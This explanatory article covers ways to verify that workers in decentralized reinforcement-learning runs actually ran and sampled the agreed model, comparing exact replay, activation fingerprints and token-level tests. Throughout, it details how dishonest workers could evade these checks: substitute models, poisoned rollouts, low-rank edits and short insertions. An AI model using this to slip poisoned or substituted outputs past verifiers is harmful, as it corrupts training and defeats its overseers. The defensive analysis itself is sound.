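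In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) get identical results on different GPUs. Their library, Gensyn's RepOps, replaces standard operations with versions that don't depend on the hardware. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many smaller products. RepOps computes different sums in parallel, in any order, but adds the terms within each sum one after another. The slowdown depends heavily on the card and the model. With RepOps, inference with a 1-billion-parameter model took 58% longer on a 40-gigabyte A100 and 218% longer on an older T4.

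| System | What can vary without changing the result | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch size | 62% (42 seconds instead of 26) |
| EigenAI | Batch size and host, with the same GPU model | 1.8% |
| RepOps | Nvidia GPU model | 98% for an 8-billion-parameter model on an 80-gigabyte A100 |

RepOps, the library by Arun and colleagues, currently works only in FP32 and on one GPU at a time. INTELLECT-2's model would need 128 gigabytes for its weights alone in FP32, more than any GPU they tested can hold. RepOps therefore couldn't have run it, and EigenAI's approach would have restricted the run to one type of GPU.

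A validator might not have to repeat the slow decoding to replay a rollout exactly. Thinking Machines Lab designed its attention kernel to give each token the same result in prefill as in decode. With such kernels, a validator could in principle run one prefill over the finished text, repeat each seeded draw from the resulting probabilities and check that it gives the worker's token. A reinforcement-learning experiment in the same post supports this, because the company matched the trainer's probabilities bit for bit with those from generation. Training also went smoothly with the match, whereas a similar run with neither the match nor a correction for the mismatch collapsed partway through.

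### How a referee settles a dispute

Rerunning needs a machine that people trust and that can run the model. INTELLECT-2 has such machines, its validators, but some networks don't. *Verde* addresses that case with refereed delegation, in which several untrusted providers do the same job and a referee with little computing power decides between them if their results differ. Canetti and colleagues had proposed the method for ordinary computer programs in 2013. Arun and colleagues describe their version mainly for training but say that it extends directly to inference. For a completion of 8,000 tokens, it would go roughly like this:

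1. Two providers generate the completion from the same weights, prompt and seed. Each sends the referee a hash (a kind of checksum) of its result. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each provider sends 20 more hashes, one for its state after every 400 tokens. The referee finds the first pair that differs. The providers rerun only those 400 tokens and send a hash for every 20, then rerun 20 tokens and send one for each. The dispute is now about a single token.
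3. Computing that token takes a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications. For each one, the providers send a hash that covers its description, inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where these hashes differ and asks both providers for the details.
4. If one provider used the wrong operation, the referee can see this from the published model. If they used different inputs, the referee checks which input matches the agreed weights or the agreed output of an earlier operation. Only if the inputs match and the outputs don't does the referee have to compute anything. It gets the inputs from the providers, runs that one operation and rejects whoever reported a different output.

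With 20 hashes a round, the providers repeat less than 6% of their original work. The referee needs about 1% of the computing resources required to run the model. The largest operation breaks down into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

If at least one provider on a job is honest, the referee accepts the correct result, however many others are dishonest. This is because an honest provider can defend every step, and bit-exact arithmetic guarantees that each step has only one correct output. The guarantee disappears if every provider on the job is dishonest, since two colluding providers can submit the same false result without causing a dispute. If an attacker controlled a quarter of the workers and the organizers paired workers at random, the attacker would have both places on one job in 16, or about 6%, and could cheat on those jobs without risk.

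The method also requires at least two providers to do every job in full. In INTELLECT-2, duplicating every rollout would raise the ratio of generation to training compute from about 4.5 to nine. RepOps would add to this: with its overhead for the 8-billion-parameter model, two runs use about four times as much compute time as one ordinary FP32 run, and roughly eight times as much as one bfloat16 run if FP32 takes twice as long. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the original compute, which is still far less than a cryptographic proof requires. But a trusted validator that needs only a prefill uses much less compute than a second provider.

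EigenAI avoids rerunning every request by accepting results unless someone challenges them within a set period. If someone challenges a result, a committee reruns the whole request and compares the bytes. One honest verifier can detect a false result by rerunning the request in time, but punishing the operator requires a committee vote. The design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposited money.

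### Exactness or tolerance

If only one output is correct, a cheater can't exploit a tolerance for small differences. A worker using a smaller model, a coarser number format or an old checkpoint would have to reproduce every bit of the agreed computation, and an edited text would fail at the first changed token. Exact replay would also stop the length attack from *Hail to the Thief* if the organizers assigned the seed, because each attempt at a prompt would then have only one valid completion. A worker that chose its own seed could try many and submit whichever completion suited the attack.

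But requiring an identical result also means rejecting work from honest operators whose hardware is faulty. During testing, Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory was changing some results, and they now require operators to turn on error correction. More importantly for a public run, the requirement excludes most volunteers' hardware or makes it run much more slowly. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) object in *TAO* that it also means giving up the GPU makers' mature libraries and redesigning many kernels by hand.

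Their alternative uses nearly the same dispute procedure but accepts small differences. Before deployment, they measure how much each operation's output normally varies between GPU types and set a limit for each operation. A challenger can start a dispute only if its own result differs by more than the limit. The system ran on A100 and H100 data-centre cards and on the RTX 4090 and RTX 6000, using vendor kernels in FP32. It added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B.

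An attacker could hide a change within the limits. Yao and colleagues tested this with attacks that used the limits to search for the most useful deviations inside them. None succeeded against the measured limits. Against looser limits, derived from the worst rounding errors that the number format allows, up to 2.4% succeeded for Qwen3-8B. However, applying the tighter, measured limits to the final disputed operation requires a vote by a committee with an honest majority. Unlike *Verde*, the system therefore can't guarantee that one honest provider is always enough.

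These attacks tried to alter the computation itself. A rollout attacker can also exploit near-ties such as "know" and "have", where an honest worker could produce either token depending on its machine. A tolerant check has to accept both, which gives the attacker a little control over the text.

An intermediate option is to require exact results only between identical GPUs. Alves and colleagues plan separate pools of verifiers for each GPU architecture. A run like INTELLECT-2 would then need validators for every type of GPU that workers bring. The organizers would also have to match the number of GPUs each worker uses, or use kernels whose results don't depend on that number. Prime Intellect instead chose activation hashes that tolerate small numerical differences, so it could accept workers with many kinds of GPU.

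## How can a hash of activations show which model was run?

An activation hash is a short fingerprint of a model's hidden states. Unlike a checksum, it can still match when two machines run the same model but round differently. Different models usually produce very different hidden states for the same text, so a fingerprint from the wrong model doesn't match the hidden states that the validator computes.

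Ong and colleagues developed TOPLOC, the method that INTELLECT-2 uses, mainly at Prime Intellect.

### How the worker builds a fingerprint

The last hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in their tests, has 4,096 numbers per token. In bfloat16 these take up about 8 kilobytes, so a worker that sent all of them for a 6,000-token completion would upload 49 megabytes. TOPLOC shrinks this about a thousandfold in four steps:

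1. For every 32 new tokens, the worker picks the 128 numbers in the last-layer hidden states that are furthest from zero, and notes their positions. It does the same once for the prompt.
2. It looks for a modulus, a number that leaves a different remainder for each of the 128 positions when it divides them. The remainders then replace the positions, which can be too large for two bytes (32 hidden states of 4,096 numbers have 131,072 positions). The search starts at 65,536 and counts down. With random positions, the first candidate worked 88% of the time.
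3. It treats the two bytes of each selected number as a whole number and finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with the remainder as $x$ and the number as $y$. The calculation uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only remainders and so never rounds.
4. It stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients and the modulus, at two bytes each. That makes 258 bytes.

A plain list of positions and values would need six bytes per entry, or 768 bytes. The polynomial is smaller because it leaves out the positions, which the validator can find for itself.

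Suppose the worker keeps three numbers instead of 128. They are at positions 1, 11 and 21, and their values are 6, 9 and 3. Let the search for a modulus start at 10. Dividing the positions by 10 leaves 1 each time, so 10 fails. Dividing by 9 leaves 1, 2 and 3, so the worker uses 9. It now needs a polynomial that gives 6, 9 and 3 at these three points. Modulo 11, the answer is

$$P(x) = x^2 + 5,$$

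since $P(1) = 6$, $P(2) = 9$ and $P(3) = 14$, which leaves 3 after division by 11. The fingerprint consists of the modulus 9 and the coefficients 5, 0 and 1.

The validator runs the same text through its own copy of the model. Suppose its three largest numbers are at positions 1, 11 and 22, with values 6, 8 and 3. The remainders after dividing the positions by 9 are 1, 2 and 4, and the worker's polynomial gives 6, 9 and 10 at these points. The first value matches, and the second is off by one, which a rounding difference could explain. The third doesn't match because position 22 wasn't on the worker's list, so the polynomial's value there is arbitrary.

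A 6,000-token rollout needs 188 fingerprints, or about 48 kilobytes. This is roughly twice the size of the text but far smaller than a checkpoint download. Ong and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model.

### How the validator compares the numbers

A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its mantissa. The exponent gives the nearest power of two below the number, and the mantissa gives the position between that power and the next in steps of 1/128. The number 13, for example, is $1.625 \times 2^3$, so its exponent is 3 and its mantissa is 80 (0.625 × 128). The next bfloat16 number up, 13.0625, has the same exponent and a mantissa of 81.

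For each of its own 128 largest numbers, the validator evaluates the worker's polynomial and compares the exponents. Where they match, it also takes the difference between the mantissas. In bfloat16, it rejects the fingerprint if any of these limits is exceeded:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Exponents that differ, out of 128 | 38 |
| Mean mantissa difference | 10 |
| Median mantissa difference | 8 |

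Honest runs also produce some mismatches. The numbers 15.9375 and 16 are neighbours in bfloat16 but have different exponents, so a small numerical difference can change the exponent. A number close to the cutoff may also be in the worker's list of 128 but not in the validator's.

### Why the largest numbers survive rounding

Each number in the last hidden state is a sum of contributions from many layers. Suppose one machine rounds a contribution to 8 and another rounds it to 8.0625, the next number that bfloat16 can represent. If the next contribution is 4, the sums are 12 and 12.0625, which have the same exponent and adjacent mantissas. If it is −8, the sums are 0 and 0.0625, whose exponents are far apart. The rounding error is the same in both cases, but it is much larger relative to the sum when large contributions cancel and leave a small result. Such cancellation is uncommon in numbers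 that end up large.

Ong and colleagues checked this by comparing exponents at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 texts from Llama 3.1 8B. Among the 128 largest numbers, 99.5% of the exponents matched exactly, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096. In the full set, about 16,000 exponents differed by 100 or more, which typically means that one machine got zero and the other didn't. Among the 128 largest, a difference that large occurred once in 256,000 comparisons.

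A shorter list would contain only the very largest numbers, but the few that cross the cutoff would make up a larger share of it. With 64 numbers instead of 128, the match rate was slightly lower, at 99.2%.

Mantissa differences grow with the length of the text because each new token depends on stored results for earlier tokens, and errors in those results accumulate. The growth was moderate, but the tests across different GPUs used completions of only 512 tokens, far shorter than many reasoning answers.

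### What "100% accuracy" covers

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected changes of model, prompt and precision with 100% accuracy. For the hardware tests, they used three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters and 400 prompts. The worker and validator ran on different combinations of an A100, one consumer RTX 4090 and two RTX 4090s. They also varied the attention kernel. For honest runs the table has the highest number of mismatched exponents, and for dishonest ones the lowest:

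| What differed between worker and validator | Mismatched exponents (of 128) |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Attention kernel | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction "Always praise tacos." | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

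The limit of 38 falls in the wide gap between 28 and 67. The hidden instructions were detectable because they were in the worker's input but not the validator's, which changed the hidden states throughout the completion. Swapping models was even easier to detect, since every exponent differed when the worker ran Llama 3.1 8B and the validator ran the 70-billion-parameter version.

The precision test detected every worker that used bfloat16 instead of the required FP32, provided the validator ran in FP32. One bfloat16 mantissa step equals 65,536 FP32 steps, so the mean difference was at least 27,892, while the FP32 limit was 256. However, the 100% figure doesn't cover workers that drop to eight or four bits to save compute when the agreed format is bfloat16, as it is in INTELLECT-2.

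Ong and colleagues also chose the limits after looking at the error statistics from their own tests, so the perfect score partly reflects that choice. The tests also can't rule out rare false alarms. With 16 fingerprints for each completion and one for each prompt, 400 prompts give 6,800 fingerprints per model in each hardware setting. If these were independent, zero false alarms would still be consistent with a rate of about one in 2,300. An INTELLECT-2 training step has 4,096 rollouts, which at 6,000 tokens each would contain about 770,000 fingerprints. At that rate, more than 300 honest fingerprints would fail. The gap between the honest maximum of 28 and the limit of 38 makes such a high rate unlikely, but measuring the actual rate would require a much larger test.

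### Smaller changes to the model

The dishonest workers in these tests made large changes. Ong and colleagues list several smaller ones that TOPLOC may miss. In preliminary experiments, they could tell FP8 from bfloat16 only by a small margin, and they suspect that detection is reliable only if the worker and the validator use the same hardware and attention kernel. They didn't test compression of the KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens and takes up much of a GPU's memory during long completions. They also expect slight fine-tuning and minor changes to the prompt to be much harder to detect.

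Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues found in *DiFR* (2025) that TOPLOC's single set of limits for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. They generated about a million tokens in each of several honest and faulty settings, using three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. When they averaged TOPLOC's error scores over several tokens and fitted a separate cutoff for each model and fault, they could detect 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens, so the fingerprints contain evidence that TOPLOC's fixed limits miss.

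Karvonen and colleagues also propose an alternative fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The worker and the validator use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, and each multiplies its full hidden state by that matrix, which leaves only a few numbers per token. This compression approximately preserves distances, so the distance between the two short vectors can be used to estimate the distance between the full hidden states. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens.

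Compressing the KV cache to FP8 changes the results less and is therefore harder to detect. The table shows how much fingerprint data each method needed to detect it in batches of 32 tokens. The target was a score of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with false alarms below 1%:

| Model and GPUs | TOPLOC | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, worker and validator on H200s | 0.63 bytes per token | 0.31 bytes per token |
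| Qwen3-30B-A3B, worker and validator on H200s | 0.56 bytes per token | 0.28 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, worker on A100, validator on H200 | 32 bytes per token | 7.25 bytes per token |

Both methods needed far less than TOPLOC's normal eight bytes per token when the GPUs matched, but TOPLOC needed four times its normal amount when they differed. In a run that accepts volunteers' hardware, the GPUs usually differ. A long rollout provides many more than 32 tokens to average over, and the validator would need them, because a cutoff that flags 1% of honest 32-token batches would flag about two batches in every honest 6,000-token rollout. The validator must also know which faults to look for, because Karvonen and colleagues fitted each cutoff using examples of the fault it was meant to detect.

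Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) ran a second outside test of TOPLOC in *TensorCommitments*, comparing it with their own method on Llama 2 13B. In their method, the worker commits to the hidden states of every layer, and the verifier selects layers and has parts of the calculation checked, without a GPU of its own. Across 100 attacks with ten random seeds each, TOPLOC detected 82.6% and their method 96.0%. TOPLOC caught nearly all the attacks modelled on the taco instruction. It did worse when the attacker added noise to early layers, swapped single names or adjectives in the prompt, or made low-rank weight edits, which change each weight matrix in only a few directions.

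Baser and colleagues designed both the competing method and the attacks, so the exact percentages deserve caution. They also report a 0% detection rate for comparing complete last-layer activations, even though they elsewhere call this approach a high-accuracy upper bound. But the missed attacks are small changes of the kind that Ong and colleagues had already said were difficult to detect. Low-rank edits are a particular concern because they are a common way to fine-tune a model and take little compute. A worker that wants to change the policy could use them to slightly bias its copy of the model, then generate the rollouts with that copy.

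### Imitating the last layer

TOPLOC examines only the last layer, so a worker could try to cheat by removing some earlier layers or by training a small model to produce the same final hidden states. Ong and colleagues consider this unlikely to work. They argue that if a small model could reliably reproduce the large one's hidden states, it would perform equally well, and small models generally don't. They allow an exception when the large model is under-trained.

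This argument is stronger for reproducing the activations exactly than for passing the check. To pass, an imitator needs to match the exponents of only 90 of the 128 largest activations, with mantissas that are close enough. It might manage this on easy text and still fail on the problems where the larger model's ability matters. The argument also assumes that a substitute is harmless if it performs equally well. That's true if the worker's operator only wants to save compute, but a poisoned copy of the policy can solve problems just as well as the original.

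A worker can generate tokens with a different model, then run the real model's prefill over them. This prefill–decode split is easier than imitation because the real model computes the fingerprints. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore classes TOPLOC among "proofs of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity".

Someone who wanted to harm honest workers could try to make their fingerprints fail by searching for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors. Ong and colleagues raise this possibility for services where customers write the prompts. It matters less in a training run, where the organizers choose the prompts.

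### A four-byte sketch

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes another decentralized reinforcement-learning network, which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its fingerprint, the grail proof, also relies on the largest activations but compresses them further. For each token position that the validator challenges, the calculation has three steps:

1. The worker takes the 32 numbers in the hidden state that are furthest from zero.
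2. It sorts each into one of 16 buckets for positive numbers or 16 for negative ones. The buckets are logarithmic, so they cover wider ranges for larger numbers, and a small rounding difference rarely moves a number into another bucket. The result is a whole number from −15 to 15.
3. It multiplies each bucket number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127, which the worker and the validator derive from shared randomness, and adds up the 32 products.

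The sum is the sketch and takes up four bytes. The validator computes a sketch from its own hidden states and accepts the worker's if the two differ by no more than a tolerance. The tolerance is 50 at the start of the text and increases for later tokens, where rounding errors have accumulated. The validator checks 16 positions, so the sketches total 64 bytes.

If three activations fall into buckets 12, −9 and 7, and their coefficients are 50, −20 and 101, the sketch is 600 + 180 + 707 = 1,487. If the third activation falls into bucket 8 on the other machine, the sketch becomes 1,588. The difference of 101 exceeds the tolerance of 50. If the third coefficient were 30, the same change would shift the sketch by only 30, and the validator would accept it.

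### Is the sketch as hard to guess as claimed?

Templar Research calculates a worker's chance of passing by guessing. Sketch values range from −60,960 to 60,960 (32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960), so there are 121,921 possible values. With a generous tolerance of 100, the validator accepts 201 of them. A single guess would therefore succeed with a probability of 0.16%, and 16 guesses in a row with a probability of about one in $2^{148}$. Templar Research describes this as 148 bits of security, above the 128 bits common in modern cryptography.

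The calculation assumes that every sketch value is equally likely. But a sketch is a sum of 32 products, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel, so most sketches are much closer to zero than to 60,960. A worker that always guessed zero would succeed considerably more than 0.16% of the time.

How much better depends on the typical bucket numbers. Suppose they are all 10 or −10. A random coefficient between −127 and 127 has a standard deviation of 73.6, so the standard deviation of the sketch is

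$$\sigma = 10 \times 73.6 \times \sqrt{32} \approx 4{,}160.$$

A sum of this many terms roughly follows a bell curve, which gives a guess of zero a success probability of

$$\frac{201}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.9\%.$$

This is about one in 52, or 5.7 bits per position, which gives roughly 90 bits over 16 positions instead of 148. Larger bucket numbers would spread the sketches out more and help the validator slightly. But a worker that knew which activations are usually large, and their usual signs, could do better than guessing zero.

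Guessing even 90 bits would take an impossible number of attempts, especially since Templar Research bans a worker for about two hours after one failure. The correction therefore changes little in practice for a worker that runs no model. Such a worker is also the least realistic opponent, because it still needs a source of plausible text.

### Why a similar model is a different problem

A worker that runs a slightly altered copy of the policy gets hidden states close to the correct ones without guessing, so detecting the change depends on how often an activation lands in a different bucket.

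If one bucket number changes by one, the sketch shifts by the size of that activation's coefficient. This stays within a tolerance of 50 for 101 of the 255 possible coefficients, or 40% of the time. The table shows how the chance of passing all 16 checks depends on the number of positions with such a change:

| Challenged positions with one changed bucket | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 1 in 3 million |
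| 4 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 100% |

A substitute model's chance of passing can therefore be anywhere from almost zero to certain, but the guessing calculation gives 148 bits in every case. Finding the chance for a particular substitute requires running it and counting how often it passes. The buckets are wide enough to absorb rounding differences between honest machines, so they also absorb small changes to the weights, which makes those changes harder for the validator to detect.

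A worker that runs an old checkpoint instead of the current one is running almost the same model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of a model's bfloat16 weights don't change from one training step to the next.

TOPLOC has the same weakness. Baser and colleagues found altered models that passed its check, even though a worker that sent random coefficients would have almost no chance of matching 90 exponents.

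### Fingerprints that need training

TOPLOC and the grail proof require a validator that can run the whole model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a fingerprint for customers who can't run it. The provider passes the last-layer hidden states of the customer's prompt through a small network, which compresses them into a vector of about 4 kilobytes. The customer runs a second small network that uses this vector to predict something the customer already knows, such as which words the prompt contains. Both networks learn this task only from the requested model's hidden states, so the prediction usually fails if the provider ran a different model.

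Without further protection, a provider could calculate a vector that produces the right prediction instead of running a language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore adds a secret that the provider doesn't know. Ong and colleagues object that a provider could obtain such a secret by signing up as a customer.

In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest provider in 3.5% of queries on average. When the provider substituted one of six smaller models, SVIP accepted it in under 3% of queries. Sun and colleagues calculate that both error rates fall below one in 100,000 when the customer combines the results of 30 queries. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second.

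SVIP is better suited to a service that offers the same model for months than to reinforcement learning. Baser and colleagues report that training its extra networks takes 261 minutes, whereas a reinforcement-learning run publishes a new checkpoint after every step. Networks trained on an early checkpoint would probably still accept later ones, but then they couldn't distinguish one checkpoint from another. Also, SVIP's vector covers only the prompt, so a provider can run the real model once over the prompt and generate the completion with a cheaper one.

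In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) tries to close this loophole by making the provider commit to its fingerprints before learning which positions the verifier will check. The fingerprints come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state using a few active features out of many thousands. For each position, the provider records the 32 strongest features from one middle layer. It then publishes a single hash that commits it to the whole record. The verifier opens a few random positions and compares them with reference values, allowing for the differences it has measured between honest machines. The method added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider processed 32 texts together.

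Liu tested 17 substitutes for models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The method rejected all of them, while an SVIP-style check that Liu built for comparison accepted them all. Some substitutes had undergone low-rank fine-tuning to imitate the features the verifier checks. The most successful of these still scored 2.8 times the rejection threshold, and attacks that optimized directly against the scoring rule did no better. This somewhat supports Ong and colleagues' view that imitation is difficult. But the evidence comes from one researcher and fairly small models, and Liu doesn't claim to detect a substitute whose weights have all been retrained.

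For a training run, the method also needs an autoencoder and reference values that fit the current policy. Liu recomputed the reference values when moving to a larger model. If the organizers didn't update them as training changed the policy, honest workers' scores could drift towards the rejection threshold.

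## How can a validator tell that the tokens were really sampled from the model?

A matching activation hash shows that the worker ran the policy over a text, but a smaller model or a person could have written that text. To find out whether the worker sampled it from the policy, the validator has to examine the tokens.

### Cheating with genuine fingerprints

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect the prefill–decode split, in which a worker generates the completion with a cheaper model and uses the policy only to run prefill over it.

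How much time a worker saves by cheating on the forward pass depends on the model it substitutes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such cheating isn't worthwhile, because the worker still has to run the correct model over every token. They put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode, so this extra pass takes 20% to 33% of the time that honest generation takes. An 8-bit copy that generates 33% faster needs 75% of the honest time, which brings the total to between 95% and 108%, so the worker gains almost nothing. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters in place of 32 billion might need only about 5%, for a total of 25% to 38%, which would save the worker most of the time.

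Templar Research saw workers use the split in the early deployment of its network. It also saw workers change the first few tokens of a completion to insert a shortcut or the answer itself. The policy then didn't need to reason through the problem, so completions became much shorter. This is attractive to workers in a network that scores them by how many valid rollouts they submit, but it harms the policy because the trainer rewards an opening that states an answer the policy hadn't worked out.

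### What the probabilities of the chosen tokens reveal

The validator's prefill gives the probability that the policy assigns to each token in the completion. A policy tends to assign fairly high probabilities to tokens in its own text, whereas text from another source contains more tokens with very low probabilities. *Hail to the Thief* includes a crude version of this test, which checks that each token is among the 50 most probable.

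Jaghouar and colleagues look at the whole distribution of these probabilities. They expect most to be close to 1 in an honest completion, with fewer and fewer at lower values. If a smaller model wrote the text, they expect a second peak near 0. They don't give a threshold or a detection rate.

Templar Research, by contrast, reports that token probabilities often have two peaks even for text that large models write themselves, while those for text from smaller models have a single peak near 0. If so, a second peak is poor evidence of cheating, and a validator should first measure what honest rollouts from the current policy look like. Templar Research tried several statistics, including measures of skew and of how clearly the distribution splits in two, but most were too noisy. The two that worked were the 10th percentile (the value that a tenth of the probabilities fall below) and, in harder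 cases, the median.

Here is an invented example with 11 tokens, so that the 10th percentile is the second-lowest value and the median is the sixth:

| Who wrote the text | Probability the policy gives each token | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 0.97, 0.88, 0.99, 0.45, 0.93, 0.99, 0.71, 0.30, 0.98, 0.62, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| A smaller model | 0.95, 0.02, 0.98, 0.40, 0.91, 0.01, 0.67, 0.96, 0.003, 0.88, 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

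The smaller model's predictions match the policy's for most tokens, so the median hardly changes. But the three tokens that the policy would almost never have sampled lower the 10th percentile from 0.45 to 0.01.

Statistics computed over a full completion can miss edits to its opening. If a worker changes eight of the first 50 tokens in a 2,000-token completion, the changed tokens make up 0.4% of the completion and barely affect its 10th-percentile token probability. But they make up 16% of the first 50 tokens, enough to determine the 10th percentile there if the policy assigns them all low probability. Templar Research therefore computes its statistics over both the full completion and an initial window.

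### Why this is soft evidence

An honest worker sometimes draws improbable tokens, and some prompts lead to less predictable text than others. Templar Research found that these tests occasionally flag honest rollouts, so it doesn't punish a worker for a single failure, although it does for a single mismatched hidden-state sketch. It bans a worker only if a significant fraction of the sampled rollouts fail in one training window, which lasts about six minutes.

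Suppose 2% of honest rollouts fail and the validator samples 100 from each worker. If the failures are independent, an honest worker has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing ten or more. A worker that generates every rollout with a small model would fail far more often. But a worker that wants to change the policy doesn't have to cheat on every rollout. Blagoev and colleagues calculated that poisoning a fifth of a group could be enough.

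Even the poisoned rollouts might pass these tests, which are much better at detecting a substitute model than a short insertion. A six-token phrase in the middle of a 1,000-token completion affects 0.6% of the probabilities, too few to move either statistic noticeably, and it lies outside the initial window. The false "5" after "2 + 2 =" is even shorter, at one token.

Even a substitute model can pass a test based on average probability. Karvonen and colleagues studied cross-entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of each token's probability under the policy, which is higher for less probable text. A model with 4-bit weights normally produces text with slightly higher cross-entropy. When they lowered its temperature to compensate, detectors based on cross-entropy performed near chance for Llama 3.1 8B. At a lower temperature, the substitute picks probable tokens more often, which offsets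 the occasional improbable one in the average.

Templar Research also requires workers to report the log-probability of each token, and these must match the correct checkpoint's values. This doesn't prevent the split, because the worker can get the correct values from its own prefill.

### Did the text end where the model ended it?

A worker can save compute by stopping a completion early and adding an end marker. INTELLECT-2 accepted a completion only if it reached the maximum length or finished with an end marker that the policy gave a probability above 0.1. That probability is normally tiny in the middle of a calculation, so a completion cut off there fails the check.

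The fixed limit also makes the validator reject some completions from honest workers. If the policy gives the end marker a probability of 5% at some point, honest sampling ends the text there one time in 20, and the validator rejects the completion. This is probably uncommon. If it happened in one completion in 1,000, INTELLECT-2 would lose about four of the 4,096 rollouts in a training step.

A dishonest worker can also end early and still make the end marker likely, by abandoning the reasoning and inserting a sentence that states a final answer. The policy may assign low probability to some tokens in that sentence, but the sentence is short, so a percentile over the full text may not reveal it. Templar Research has a similar rule, which requires the end marker's probability to be consistent with the model.

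### Replaying the random draw

All of these tests check whether the policy could plausibly have produced a token. If the validator knows the seed, it can determine which token the software should have sampled.

vLLM, the program that INTELLECT-2's workers used, draws tokens with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. Instead of drawing one random number per position, it draws one for every token in the vocabulary, converts it into noise, and adds the noise to the token's score. The token with the highest total wins:

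$$\text{chosen token} = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\,\big(z_i + T g_i\big), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking model output, gives the standard result that this method chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, so the noise doesn't distort the policy. Anyone with the seed can recreate the noise. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* derives the noise at each position from a hash of the seed and the position number, so a validator can compute the noise for every position at once.

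The validator runs its prefill, adds the noise and finds the winner at each position. It then calculates how far the submitted token $t$ falls short:

$$d = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

If the worker submitted the winner, $d$ is zero. Take the text "2 + 2 =" at a temperature of 1, with three candidates:

| Token | Score $z$ | Random number $u$ | Noise $g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
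| "4" | 6.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 6.37 |
| "5" | 1.0 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| "6" | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.02 |

The noise favours "5", but "4" still has the highest score. Submitting "5" therefore gives a deviation of 6.37 − 3.25 = 3.12. The policy gives "5" a probability of 0.7% in this example, so "5" would pass a test that accepts any of the 50 most probable tokens. An honest worker could sample "5", but only with a different seed.

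Rounding differences mostly cause small deviations. For example, Yuan and colleagues found a near-tie between "know" (49.75% in one hardware setting, 46.64% in the other) and "have" (43.91% and 46.65%). Each token's score is the logarithm of its probability plus its noise. If the noise is 0.20 for "know" and 0.30 for "have", "know" wins in the first setting with a score of −0.50 against −0.52, and "have" wins in the second with −0.46 against −0.56. A worker with the first setting would submit "know", and a validator with the second would calculate a deviation of only 0.10.

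Karvonen and colleagues call this method Token-DiFR. It adds no overhead for the worker and requires no fingerprints, only the seed and the same sampling code, which is usually a few dozen lines. The validator assigns the maximum deviation to any token that its own sampling filters would have excluded. It caps the largest deviations, then averages the deviations over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

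### How many tokens does the test need?

Across different GPUs and software, honest workers chose the same token as the validator about 99% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and 95% to 98% of the time with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the worker used the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens still matched, because the model is often nearly certain of the next token and the sampling noise then makes no difference. The validator can therefore detect a wrong seed only from the minority of positions where more than one token was plausible.

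The table has the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with honest runs from both A100 and H200 GPUs. As before, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with false alarms limited to 1%:

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | KV cache in FP8 | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
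| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline claim is a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that score covers the full range of false-alarm rates. When the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, the score at 300 tokens is 0.98.

The wrong-seed column is the closest to the prefill–decode split. That text came from the correct model, so a probability test would have shown little wrong with it, but about 100 tokens were enough to show that it hadn't been sampled with the agreed seed. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a much smaller model, but its text should deviate at least as much. Token-DiFR also still detected the 4-bit model after they tuned its temperature.

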